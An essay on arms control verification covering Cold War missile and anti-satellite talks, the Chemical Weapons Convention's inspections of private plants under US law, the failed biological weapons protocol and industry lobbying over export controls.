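On 21 January 1964, Lyndon Johnson proposed to a disarmament conference in Geneva that the United States and the Soviet Union freeze their numbers of long-range and medium-range missiles, bombers and missile defences.

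In the early 1960s, a missile and a space rocket were much the same machine. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957 on a modified missile, and the United States sent astronauts into orbit on modified Atlas missiles. According to an American intelligence estimate of 1962, the Soviet space and missile programmes "used the same boosters and launching facilities". If a freeze had covered missiles but not space rockets, either side could have stockpiled space rockets and turned them into missiles later.

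The terms that American officials drafted tried to close this gap. Each side could build as many space rockets as it liked, but it would have to

- declare the factories that made missiles and space rockets
- announce how many space rockets it planned to produce
- give notice of every launch and let observers look at the rocket beforehand
- say what each space rocket was for, so that neither side could stockpile them

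The Soviet Union refused the inspections, and the United States, which had publicly proposed them, would probably not have accepted them either. In an internal memo of July 1964, American officials considered inspections to check a ban on re-entry vehicles, the parts of missiles that carry warheads back through the atmosphere. They worried that these might reveal sensitive information about American warheads and the devices that help them get past defences. The officials decided that inspections of plants that made re-entry vehicles were not in the American interest. A senior official later told the journalist John Newhouse that mutual inspections were no more acceptable to the Americans than to the Russians.

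Eight years later, the same two countries agreed to SALT I, which involved no inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites, which let each side watch the other's silos. Vaynman and Volpe argue that missiles and space rockets had also become easier to tell apart. By the 1970s, missiles sat in hardened silos at remote sites and tended to burn solid fuel. Space rockets were larger than before, burned liquid fuel and spent days on the pad at well-known launch centres. A third explanation is that the American lead of 1964 had nearly disappeared by the time of SALT I. Coe and Vaynman mention that lead only in a footnote.

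All three conditions changed between the two negotiations, so comparing the negotiations can't show which condition mattered most, though the terms of the agreements offer a hint. The freeze would have covered missiles and their production, while SALT I covered silos and submarine tubes, which have no civilian counterpart. Just by changing what they counted, negotiators made the limited items somewhat easier to distinguish from civilian technology, but they left warheads uncapped.

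### The anti-satellite talks

In the 1960s, outsiders could usually work out what a satellite was for. Spy satellites flew over the poles so that the whole Earth turned beneath them. In 1969, an American analyst showed that published information was often enough to identify a Soviet satellite's type. American officials considered inspecting launches to enforce the Outer Space Treaty but decided against it, partly because the Soviet Union might have asked to inspect American spy satellites before launch.

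During the 1970s, spacecraft became able to manoeuvre, meet and dock. A craft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also ram it. The Soviet Union was already testing an anti-satellite weapon that flew up to its target and exploded, and the United States was developing the space shuttle. Some Soviet analysts feared the shuttle might attack their satellites or drop a nuclear bomb on Moscow.

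Jimmy Carter's government opened talks with the Soviet Union in 1978 on a ban on anti-satellite weapons. The difficulty was that a spacecraft built for another purpose could also serve as a weapon, which negotiators called residual capability. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle. The Americans replied that the shuttle was a civilian vehicle, but they had no good way to prove that it would never be used in an attack. The Americans also worried about weapons hidden on Soviet satellites. The talks had already stalled when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979.

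The Soviet worry had some basis. In November 1984, a shuttle crew caught two stranded communications satellites and brought them back to earth. The owners welcomed this, but a crew could in principle have taken a satellite the same way without its owner's consent.

In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union proposed several treaties to ban weapons from space, and the Reagan administration rejected them. In a 1984 report to Congress, the administration argued that any country that routinely docked spacecraft, as the Soviet Union did, could use docking as cover to develop a spacecraft that would "detonate next to" another country's satellite. It said that checking compliance might require each side to have access to the other's spacecraft. Access to American spacecraft could create "an unacceptable risk" to secret information, and inspections could also harm civilian uses of space. Further talks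 in the late 1980s also ended without limits.

The Carter talks are better evidence for Vaynman and Volpe's theory than the 1984 report, which they treat as strong evidence because it mentions both halves of the trade-off. The administration that wrote the report was explaining to Congress why it wasn't negotiating a ban. It also wanted an anti-satellite weapon of its own and a missile defence in space, and a device that can hit a missile in space can usually hit a satellite. It therefore had strong reasons to stress how hard a ban would be to verify. Carter's government said it wanted a ban, and its officials still thought verification would be extremely difficult.

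The United States and the Soviet Union showed some restraint without a treaty. The Soviet Union announced in 1983 that it would stop testing anti-satellite weapons. In 1985, after an American test had destroyed an old satellite, Congress barred further tests against objects in space for as long as the Soviet Union refrained from testing. Neither side needed inspectors, because a test against a target in orbit is easy to see. Since 2022 the United States and more than thirty other countries have promised not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, though Russia and China have not joined them. A ban on tests does not remove existing weapons, but countries can check compliance without having to determine whether a docking spacecraft is meant as a weapon.

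### How much the grid explains

Vaynman and Volpe sensibly left out components and general tools such as semiconductors, engines and electricity. Most of these would have fallen in the dead zone, and the absence of treaties on them would have looked like support for their theory, even though few governments ever wanted such treaties.

Their results still support one of the two measures much better than the other. The counts below include terms that victors imposed on defeated countries.

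| Category | Episodes | Episodes with some agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to distinguish, niche | 2 | 2 |
| Easy to distinguish, widely used | 16 | 16 |
| Hard to distinguish, niche | 6 | 3 |
| Hard to distinguish, widely used | 5 | 1 |

States reached some agreement in all 18 episodes where the technology was easy to distinguish, but in only 4 of the other 11. Integration seems to matter much less. It makes no difference in the first two rows, and the gap between the last two could easily be chance. If the 4 agreements were spread at random across those 11 episodes, niche technologies would have 3 or more about 35 percent of the time.

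Coding chemical technology differently would nearly close the gap. Armies use chemical weapons for few purposes, but the civilian economy uses chemicals widely. Vaynman and Volpe count chemical technology as niche because they think governments care most about military secrets. That rule is defensible, but chemical companies care about trade secrets too. If chemical technology were in the dead zone, the last two rows would show two agreements out of five and two out of six. The dead zone would also contain the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has some of the most extensive inspections of any treaty.

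Integration is supposed to affect the terms of an agreement as well as whether states reach one, and the evidence is better for the effect on terms. Naval powers limited warships without letting inspectors into their shipyards, while many governments let inspectors into their nuclear plants.

Some of the cases are also weak tests of the theory. Vaynman and Volpe rate the failed freeze of 1964 as strong support for their prediction that arms control has modest prospects for niche technologies that are hard to distinguish. A successful freeze with inspectors would also have supported it. They count the Biological Weapons Convention as support for the dead zone because it has no inspections, though most states have joined the ban.

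The dead zone contains few good tests of the grid. Few governments have wanted to limit motor vehicles, and the United States preferred voluntary norms on cyber weapons to a treaty. Space is the best test, because the two sides negotiated repeatedly and left records, but American plans for missile defence make even that test ambiguous. The grid seems useful as a list of problems that negotiators will face, but is much weaker as a forecast that they will fail.

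### What changes when the technology doesn't

Technology can't explain why negotiations over the same weapon fail in one year and succeed a few years later. The missiles that the INF Treaty banned in 1987 were much the same as those the United States and the Soviet Union had failed to limit in 1983.

In her 2026 book, Vaynman argues that agreements become more likely when a rival's domestic politics become volatile, for example because of a new leader, a change of ministers or public unrest. Such events make other governments less sure what they are dealing with. Most theories treat this uncertainty as a danger, but she thinks it also creates opportunities.

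Some governments start out expecting their rival to cheat, so they sign nothing. Suppose an agreement with Sudland is worth 4 to Norland if Sudland complies. If Sudland cheats, Norland loses 3 with inspectors in place and 8 without them. If Norland thinks there is a 90 percent chance that Sudland will cheat, even the agreement with inspectors is worth

0.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.3

Then Sudland's old leader dies and nobody knows much about the new one. If Norland now puts the chance of cheating at 50 percent, the agreement is worth 0.5 with inspectors and −2 without them. Norland still doesn't trust Sudland, but an agreement with strict inspections is now worth the risk. Vaynman calls this path "risking".

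Other governments start out on fairly good terms and rely on informal understandings. When a rival's politics become unsettled, they hedge by putting those understandings in writing and adding a modest exchange of information. They don't need intrusive inspections because they still think the rival will probably comply.

The INF Treaty is her main example of risking. On 10 September 1987, Ronald Reagan's advisers met him in Miami to settle the treaty's remaining problems, and they disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. In Moscow, Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had been trying to work out what Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran-Contra scandal and his party's losses in the 1986 elections meant. Neither side was sure of the other, and the treaty they signed that December had very intrusive inspections.

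This case fits her theory, but it also fits a simpler one, that Gorbachev wanted deep cuts and his predecessors didn't. The two explanations differ on what happens when a hard-liner takes over. If uncertainty is what matters, an agreement should also become somewhat more likely when an unknown hard-liner arrives, at least until other governments work out what he wants. Vaynman is right to test her argument statistically on her collection of agreements as well as in case studies, because a few famous treaties can't show which explanation is correct.

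Political volatility alone is not enough to produce agreements, since leaders change often and agreements are still rare. In the late 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed missiles and anti-satellite weapons at the same time, with the same doubts about each other. They signed the INF Treaty but set no limits on anti-satellite weapons, which suggests that the subject of the negotiations also matters.

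## How a treaty limit reaches a private company

The United States could promise in 1987 to destroy its Pershing II missiles because the government owned them. Private companies own the country's chemical plants, so when the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention ten years later, it had to promise that companies that had not signed the treaty would follow its rules. It also had to promise that some of them would let in foreign inspectors.

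### From the treaty to the factory gate

A treaty binds states, not companies. To apply a limit to its companies, a state usually has to make the forbidden activity a crime, license the riskiest permitted activities, collect reports from companies and give inspectors legal access. In some countries a ratified treaty automatically becomes domestic law, but prosecutors still generally need a statute that defines the crime and the penalty.

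The convention's text, published by the OPCW, requires each member to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids the state to do. Each member also sets up a national authority, an office that deals with both companies and the OPCW. Australia's law provides for permits, record keeping and the country's own inspectors (Australian Government, 1994). Britain's national authority contacts about 350 organisations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026).

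The United States was slow to do this. It ratified the convention in April 1997, but Congress passed the implementing law only in October 1998. The Federal Register (1999), the government's official journal, published detailed rules for companies on 30 December of that year. Routine inspections of American industry therefore could not begin until 2000, although inspectors had been visiting British industrial sites since 1998.

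### One plant, from declaration to inspection

Imagine a company called Millbrook that makes 50 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year at a plant in Ohio. Ink makers use thiodiglycol as a solvent, but it is also a precursor of mustard gas. The general-purpose criterion allows Millbrook to make it for ink, but the company must declare its production because thiodiglycol is on one of the convention's three schedules.

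Schedule 1 contains nerve agents, mustard gas and other chemicals with very few peaceful uses, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 contains chemicals with some commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, a gas that killed many soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. The convention also covers large plants that make other organic chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to making weapons.

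| What the plant makes | Declares above | Inspectors may visit above | Minimum notice | Longest visit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thiodiglycol and most other Schedule 2 chemicals | 1 tonne a year | 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 chemicals | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

A few Schedule 2 chemicals have much lower thresholds. For plants in the last row, the declaration threshold is 30 tonnes if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine.

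Each year Millbrook tells the US government how much thiodiglycol it made, what the buyers wanted it for and how much it expects to make next year. The government passes this on to the OPCW. Because 50 tonnes is above the inspection threshold, the OPCW can choose to inspect the plant, on a date that Millbrook should not be able to predict. It gives the government at least 48 hours' notice, and the government has six hours to tell the company, so the plant manager may have only 42 hours to prepare. The UK Government (2016) publishes a guide that explains the whole process to British plants.

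The inspectors check that the plant makes no Schedule 1 chemicals, that its output matches its declaration, and that nobody has diverted any thiodiglycol. They can follow the pipes from the feed tanks through the reactor to storage, compare the records, and take samples. On the first visit, they also draft an agreement with the government about what later teams may see.

Inspectors rarely visit most plants. From 2016 to 2025, British organisations filed 773 annual declarations for the last row of the table, and those sites received 40 inspections. At that rate, a site that declares every year can expect an inspection about once every 19 years, compared with about once every ten years for Schedule 2. The pandemic lowered both inspection rates.

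Inspectors made 200 industry visits in 39 countries in 2025, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). The OPCW plans 210 visits in 2026 and 241 in 2027, but the director-general warned that travel costs and poor security might make the 2026 plan unachievable. Some declarations also arrive late. Of the 88 members that declared facilities or activities for 2023, 68 did so on time (OPCW, 2025).

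Inspectors can visit the smallest share of plants in the countries that have the most. For the plants in the last two rows of the table, a country can receive at most three inspections a year plus a number equal to 5 percent of its declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country reaches that maximum at 340 sites, so in a country with 2,000 sites, inspectors could visit only 1 percent of them in a year. These inspections make it risky to produce weapons at a declared plant, but they do little to find an undeclared one.

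### Protecting trade secrets

Millbrook's managers may worry less about the thiodiglycol than about the process next door, which a foreign competitor would like to copy. The convention's answer is managed access, in which the inspected state and the inspectors negotiate what the inspectors will see. The state can, for example:

- remove papers from offices and cover equipment
- log off computers
- restrict the analysis of samples to whether they contain scheduled chemicals or their breakdown products
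- let inspectors choose some of the buildings at random instead of entering all of them
- admit only one inspector to a particularly sensitive area

If the state withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' doubts in another way, perhaps by lifting part of a cover or letting them look in from the doorway. The rule on samples handles the trade-off between transparency and security especially well, because a test can show that there is no sarin in a tank without revealing what is in it. The test works because the inspectors know which molecules to look for.

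These rules matter most in a challenge inspection, in which one member accuses another of cheating and names the site. The accused government may learn the location only 12 hours before the inspectors land, though it can take up to 108 hours after they land to let them into the site. No member asked for a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well managed access would work against a government that was hiding a violation.

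Inspectors sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave the job. If an inspector leaks a secret, the OPCW can punish them, but under the convention the organisation itself is not liable, so the company has to seek compensation from someone else.

### The American law of 1998

Under the U.S. *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*, the government must first ask the owner for consent to an inspection. The owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason". The government can then ask a judge for a warrant.

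The government needs only an administrative warrant for a routine inspection. It must show that the plant is subject to inspection and that the OPCW chose it by the proper procedure, but it doesn't have to suspect the company of wrongdoing. A challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant, for which the government must show probable cause that someone has broken the law. Once an inspection is authorised, obstructing it can cost a company up to $25,000 a day, and a person who knowingly obstructs it can go to prison for up to a year.

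An FBI agent accompanies the inspectors. Staff of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies may not join them, presumably so that companies don't fear fines for unrelated offences. Inspectors may not see research, pricing or patent data unless the convention requires it.

The law also lets a company sue the United States if it loses a trade secret because of an inspection. The company must give a year's notice, during which the government seeks redress through diplomacy. In court, the company must first present evidence that an inspector or official took or disclosed the secret without permission, and the government must then disprove the claim. If the government pays, it is supposed to recover the money from those responsible, and foreign inspectors who caused the loss face sanctions for at least ten years.

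Congress added three exemptions that fit badly with the convention:

- The president may refuse any inspection that he decides may threaten national security. The convention lets a state protect secrets during a challenge inspection but gives it no right to refuse one.
- Samples may not leave the country for analysis. This prevents the OPCW from sending a disputed sample to a laboratory that has no connection with the inspected state.
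- Companies need not report mixtures with less than 10 percent of a Schedule 2 chemical or 80 percent of a Schedule 3 chemical. A plant could make 300 tonnes of a liquid that is 75 percent triethanolamine, a Schedule 3 chemical, and report nothing. The liquid would contain 225 tonnes of the chemical, which is above the threshold for inspection.

The convention left the rule on mixtures for members to settle later, and in 2000 they agreed on a threshold of 30 percent for Schedule 3 chemicals. The other two exemptions do more damage, even if no president ever refuses an inspection, because they give other governments an excuse to copy them into their own laws. A government that was hiding weapons could then use the power to refuse inspections to keep them hidden.

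### Nuclear plants and small laboratories

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. Many of these plants belong to companies, such as the electric utilities that run Japan's reactors. The legal chain is much the same as for chemicals. The IAEA has an agreement with the state, the state licenses the company, and the company keeps accounts of its nuclear material.

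Inspectors can check these accounts against the material actually at the plant. If a plant starts the year with 400 kg of uranium, receives 1,000 kg and ships 950 kg, it should have 450 kg left. If inspectors find 447 kg, the company has to explain the other 3 kg. Thiodiglycol is harder to follow because customers use it up making other products.

Nuclear plants are also few, large and expensive, and companies have always needed permission to run them. In the United States, a 1946 law made the government the owner of all fissile material, and companies could not own any until 1964. The government therefore started with a list of everyone who had the material, whereas a government that wants to regulate an established industry first has to find the companies.

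Accounting alone is not enough at the largest plants. A plant that separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent could lose track of 80 kg, and the IAEA treats 8 kg as enough for a bomb. The agency therefore also relies on cameras, seals and frequent visits.

Small laboratories are much harder to inspect than enrichment plants. Twenty inspections a year would cover all of 20 enrichment plants but only 0.4 percent of 5,000 laboratories. A laboratory also looks ordinary from outside and can move to another building. The Chemical Weapons Convention largely avoids the problem by exempting laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine. National law can go further. Britain requires a licence to hold these chemicals at all, with limited exceptions, and in 2025 it gave individual licences to 11 organisations, only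 two of which could produce the chemicals.

The exemption is reasonable because 100 grams of nerve agent is of little use to an army, though it could still kill many people. The same exemption would make no sense for germs, because a small amount can multiply into a large one.

### Searches, property and speech

The US Supreme Court held in 1957 that a treaty cannot override the Constitution. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state facing a challenge inspection must give the greatest access it can, "taking into account any constitutional obligations" about property and searches. Another treaty could include the same clause, but American courts would still decide what it permits.

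The law on routine searches is fairly settled. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled for an Idaho businessman who had turned away a workplace safety inspector. It held that the government needs a warrant if the owner objects, but can get one by showing that it chose the site under a neutral plan. The 1998 law follows this approach. Inspectors need no warrant in a few closely regulated industries. In 2015 the court named only four (liquor, guns, mining and car junkyards) and refused to add hotels, so this exception would probably not cover software companies either.

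The law on challenge inspections is less settled. The government requesting one may have good intelligence that it won't show to an American judge. Without probable cause, the judge could not issue a warrant, and the United States could then violate the treaty by obeying its own law. Although Congress did not ask courts to accept a lower standard, they might do so.

The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property, and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses them after promising not to. It is less clear whether an inspection can itself be a taking of property. In 2021 the court held that California had taken farmers' property by giving union organisers a right to enter their land, but it made an exception for access that the government reasonably requires in return for a licence. That exception probably covers inspections of a nuclear plant, but a company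 that needs no licence would have a stronger claim.

The government usually owes owners nothing when a new rule makes their goods unsaleable, and the court has said that owners of personal property should expect this risk. If the government seizes the goods, it normally has to pay, unless they are contraband. A treaty that stopped companies from using expensive equipment would fall somewhere between these cases, and whether the government had to pay would depend on how much value the owners lost and what they could reasonably have expected.

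Speech is the least settled of the three. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on it. Federal appeals courts held in 2000 and 2001 that the First Amendment protects computer code. The 2001 court still upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed. It is even less clear how these rulings apply to an AI model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, which a computer can run but nobody can read as an argument.

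A limit on large machines or dangerous materials would therefore be on much firmer ground than a limit on publishing research.

How far Congress can go to carry out a treaty is also unsettled. In 1920 the Supreme Court let Congress use a treaty to regulate something that might otherwise have been left to the states. The question came up again when federal prosecutors used the 1998 law to charge a Pennsylvania woman with using a chemical weapon. She had put toxic chemicals on the doorknob, car door and mailbox of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn on her thumb. In 2014 the court threw out the conviction by reading the law narrowly, which let it avoid deciding whether Congress had gone too far. Three justices would have limited Congress's power.

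### What the government doesn't know or control

National authorities depend heavily on what companies tell them. This works fairly well for chemicals, because officials can ask how many tonnes a plant made and compare the answer with its sales. It works less well when the limit concerns what a new product can do, because the company's own engineers may not know until they test it, and the government may have nobody who can repeat the test.

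In RSIS's *Barriers to New Arms Control Regulation on AI* (2023), Simon Cleobury of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy notes that many of the major players in AI are private and argues that they need to be included in the discussions. Their advice would help negotiators write rules that companies can follow, as the chemical industry's advice did for the Chemical Weapons Convention. But officials who know only what the companies tell them will struggle to judge whether an objection is technical or commercial.

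Companies can also move abroad to escape a limit. The convention requires each member to apply its criminal law to companies on its territory and to its own citizens anywhere, but not to its companies' foreign subsidiaries. This gap matters little for chemicals because nearly every state has joined, and members may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with those that haven't. It would matter a lot if a treaty had only a few members and limited a product that customers can use over the internet.

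Staff take knowledge with them when they leave. In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. He went home to Pakistan in 1975 with centrifuge designs and a list of suppliers, which helped Pakistan build nuclear weapons. Safeguards on Urenco's uranium could not have stopped him, because he didn't need to take uranium.

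Code is even easier to move. In the 1990s the United States restricted the export of strong encryption software but not of printed books. In 1997 supporters of an encryption program called PGP printed its source code in books, shipped them to Europe and scanned them back into a computer. The government could have restricted the books too, but that would have strengthened the free speech objections to its rules. It relaxed most of the controls in 2000.

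### Weapons made to order and products made for sale

A treaty limit can be easy to apply to private companies when the government is their only buyer. Companies built the American missiles that the INF Treaty banned, and Soviet inspectors lived for years beside a Utah plant owned by one of these companies, Hercules, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II there. The government had ordered the missiles, paid for their development and written the specifications, so it knew what they could do. It also owned all of them and could end production simply by not buying more.

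When companies develop a product for the market, the government may be one customer among millions. Cancelling its orders would not stop production, so it needs a law that applies to every producer, including ones it has never dealt with. The companies have spent their own money and expect to earn it back, and their customers may depend on the product.

The government could buy only from companies that agree to inspections. In 1998, Congress barred it from requiring companies to waive constitutional rights in connection with the Chemical Weapons Convention to win a contract, although it may still inspect whether a company is carrying out the contract. A later Congress could allow such a requirement for another technology, but it would put little pressure on a company that earns most of its money from other customers.

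## When companies oppose limits and when they support them

People often merge the claim that companies successfully lobby against arms control limits with the claim that governments avoid limits to protect national industry. According to the second claim, governments do this whether or not companies lobby them, because they want the jobs, exports and technical lead.

The two claims need different evidence. Payments to a lobbyist show only that companies tried to influence a government. Better evidence that they succeeded would be that the government changed its position after they complained, or overruled its own officials to please them. Evidence for the second claim would be that officials raised commercial worries before any company did, or kept opposing a limit on an industry's behalf when the industry accepted it. A government may also object for military reasons but cite industry's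 interests because that sounds better.

### Shearer at Geneva

In 1927 three American shipbuilders, Bethlehem, Newport News and American Brown Boveri, paid a publicist named William Shearer to attend the Geneva naval conference, where the United States, Britain and Japan were negotiating limits on cruisers. This became a public scandal in 1929, when Shearer sued the companies for $257,655 in back pay. According to Time's *Arson*, he said they had already paid him $25,000. A shipbuilding executive told the Senate that Shearer had received about $46,750 but that he had no authority to enter the cruiser dispute. Bethlehem wrote to Herbert Hoover that, as far as its chairman could recall, he first heard of Shearer months after the conference (The American Presidency Project (1929)).

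Shearer spent six weeks in Geneva spreading statistics meant to keep the Americans and British from agreeing on cruiser tonnage, according to Time's *Lobbyist Shearer*. William Bridgeman, who had led the British delegation, accused him of deliberately misrepresenting a statement that Britain would not dispute the American claim to parity (*Against Britain*). The journalist Drew Pearson testified that Shearer was often with the naval experts and seemed to have real influence against Anglo-American goodwill (Poverty Bay Herald's *U.S. Naval Scandal* (1929)).

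When the conference failed, Shearer took the credit. He had reason to exaggerate, since he sold his services for a living and later sued over his fee. But before the Senate he did not claim to have broken up the conference, and he said that no American delegate had wanted it to fail (*Naval Propagandist*).

Shearer probably did not change the result at Geneva, because the American and British navies would have disagreed without him. The American delegation opened by proposing 250,000 to 300,000 tons of cruisers for each of the two largest navies, while Britain's plan for seventy cruisers, 15 of 10,000 tons and 55 of 7,500 tons, came to 562,500 tons. Shearer said that naval officers had supplied his data, and he named four admirals (*Shearer Patriot, Not Propagandist*), so he may mostly have repeated the US Navy's own case. One congressman blamed Admiral Hilary Jones, the navy's chief adviser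 at Geneva, and told Hoover that no good could come of any conference Jones advised (message printed with Hoover's *Telegram Denying Association of Admiral Hilary Jones With William B. Shearer*).

At the London conference of 1930, the two governments agreed on a cruiser cap after Britain had cut its requirement from seventy ships to fifty and politicians had taken over much of the bargaining from the admirals. Their agreement is some evidence that Shearer didn't cause the failure in 1927, since American shipyards had about as much to lose from a cap in both years. But it isn't conclusive, because the scandal had broken only a few months earlier and no shipbuilder could then have risked sending someone like him.

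He may have had more influence in Washington than in Geneva, since legislators were probably easier to sway than delegates who had admirals at their side and instructions from their governments. In 1928, when the House passed a bill for fifteen cruisers, he was at the Capitol handing out pamphlets with the same arguments he had used in Geneva. According to Time, few congressmen realised where the material came from.

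### The protocol for biological weapons

In 1995 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would add inspections to the treaty. In 2001 the chairman of the talks, Tibor Tóth, proposed a 218-page compromise. Under it, member states would declare their most relevant laboratories and plants. Inspectors would visit some of these at random and others to clear up questions, and a member that suspected cheating could ask for an investigation. On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the text. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, said no modification could make the protocol achieve its objectives (USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001)).

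American drug companies had opposed inspections for years. A company's most valuable property may be a microbe that makes its product, and a thief needs only a tiny sample because the microbe multiplies. *Biological Weapons Convention*, an article with an industry co-author, quotes a statement in a 1999 congressional bill that losing a single strain during an inspection could cost billions of dollars. In 1998 the drug makers' trade association, PhRMA, also warned of damaged reputations and extra costs (BWPP's *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011*).

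Companies also thought routine visits would be useless, Seachrist reported, because inspectors would announce them well in advance and a cheat could flush out the equipment with bleach before they arrived. And they remembered a 1994 visit by Russian officials to a Pfizer plant in Indiana, which the State Department had arranged and handled badly.

Mahley's main argument was about detection. He said the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of facilities relevant to the convention. States would declare only some of theirs, and inspectors would visit only some of those. If a country had 10,000 such facilities, declared 100 and received five visits a year, a weapons laboratory placed at random among the 10,000 would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of a visit in any year.

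But Rosenberg's *Allergic Reaction*, written shortly before the rejection, cites Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director of the CIA. He argued that a government trying to cheat would ideally hide a secret laboratory in a commercial plant, where nobody would wonder about the equipment. If the plant is declared and inspectors may visit, the government has to build somewhere else in secret, which is harder and riskier. Dando and Whitby (2025) also cite MacEachin's reasoning as a clear case for combining declarations with routine and challenge inspections.

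The government also had secrets to protect. Mahley said that the United States had the most extensive biodefence programme that any participant had described, and that the protocol would put it at risk. In September 2001 journalists revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ plant from commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same. American officials considered this work defensive, but other governments might not have agreed.

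Trade secrets look like the weakest of the three explanations for the rejection. Mahley himself had told Congress in September 2000 that chemical inspections had shown companies' secrets could be protected, and that the impact on American plants should be manageable. The 2001 text exempted most drug plants from declaration, allowed no sampling on ordinary visits and let the host government control access. Other countries had reported on 12 trial visits and concluded from each that inspectors could do useful work without learning confidential information. European drug companies, some of them part of the same multinationals, were helping governments that supported the protocol.

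Rosenberg concludes that American officials encouraged industry's complaints and used them to hide other concerns. She was campaigning for the protocol, but some later evidence fits her view. In 2004, more than a dozen American industry experts joined a project to plan trial inspections that would protect trade and defence secrets (CSIS, 2004). The doubts about detection seem to have been sincere, though. The Obama administration declined to revive the protocol in 2009 because it thought the protocol would not achieve meaningful verification (Tucker, in *Seeking Biosecurity Without Verification*).

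The companies did help to weaken the draft protocol. The United States insisted on narrower declarations than European governments wanted, citing its drug industry and its biodefence research (Arms Control Association). A protocol that left out most drug plants was less likely to catch violators, and American officials then gave its gaps as a reason to reject it. So lobbying may have contributed indirectly to the rejection, even if few officials in 2001 were thinking mainly of the companies.

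Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, thinks the talks would have failed anyway, because some other states had wanted to weaken the convention all along. One delegation demanded that members of the protocol dissolve their separate export control groups, which the United States would not consider.

### Limits that suppliers set among themselves

An export control limits the transfer of a product. Countries that make the product agree on which versions need a licence before anyone may sell them abroad, and each country enforces the list on its own companies. Buyers have no vote on what the list includes. The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement work this way, and so does the Australia Group, which covers materials and equipment useful in chemical and biological weapons.

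If Norland and Sudland are the only makers of the Lamprey's sonar, they can keep it from Ostland without Ostland's consent and without inspecting anything. This works only until a third country sells the same sonar. After that, the control's main effect is that Norland's and Sudland's companies lose customers. Companies therefore tend to object much less to a control that also applies to their foreign competitors.

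The Wassenaar Arrangement's 2013 controls on tools for "intrusion software" came after the Arab Spring revealed how repressive governments used Western commercial products (Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (2017)). They targeted companies like FinFisher and Hacking Team (SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Industry Remains Concerned Over Wassenaar Arrangement*).

The members defined intrusion software as software that avoids detection or defeats the protections on a computer or phone, and that either takes or changes data or makes a program run instructions from outside. They controlled the products that create, deliver or operate intrusion software, but not the software itself. They also controlled the "technology" for developing intrusion software, which in export law includes technical know-how.

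The control on technology covered defensive research. Suppose a researcher in Berlin finds a flaw in an American web browser. To prove the flaw is real, she writes a short program that gets past the browser's protections and opens the computer's calculator. This is a standard, harmless demonstration, but it fits the definition of intrusion software. When she emails the browser's maker to explain how the program works, she is exporting technology for developing intrusion software. She might need a licence to send the email, and the flaw would stay unfixed while she waited. Published information was exempt, so she could have made the same details public without a licence, even though criminals could then read them.

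Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* examines the wording of the controls. Officials who had worked on them assured both Privacy International and Just Security that they did not mean to restrict legitimate research. But customs officers enforce the controls as written, and "technology for development" was standard language that the members used throughout the list.

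Every member except the United States put the controls into national law, according to The Hill. The US Commerce Department proposed its version in May 2015 and received what Covington's *Cyber surveillance* (2018) calls a "deluge" of comments, many of them critical. The department did not adopt it, and American officials took the issue back to the Wassenaar members. In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose security flaws or respond to cyberattacks. The United States issued its own rule in 2021, with a licence exception for much ordinary security work.

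This is the clearest case here of companies changing a government's position. The United States had agreed to the controls and drafted a rule to apply them, but backed down after the comments. However, the companies were largely right about the wording, and academics with no commercial interest made the same objection. The revision also kept spyware sellers subject to export controls. Italy had withdrawn Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016, and the new exemptions did not cover selling spyware to a foreign police force.

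### Why chemical companies backed a treaty

In April 1997, the main chemical industry association was lobbying for the Chemical Weapons Convention as the US Senate prepared to vote on it. The association's president, Frederick Webber, testified that the industry had worked on the treaty with Republican and Democratic administrations for about 20 years (Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997)). Companies had helped write the inspection rules and tested them in seven trial inspections, according to *Industry, business support CWC* (1997), a White House advocacy sheet.

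The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that don't join. The United States had insisted on these restrictions to press other countries to join, but they would apply to American companies if the Senate rejected the convention. The industry association estimated that this would put up to $600 million a year in sales at risk. The White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention repeated that figure in *Industry strongly supports CWC*.

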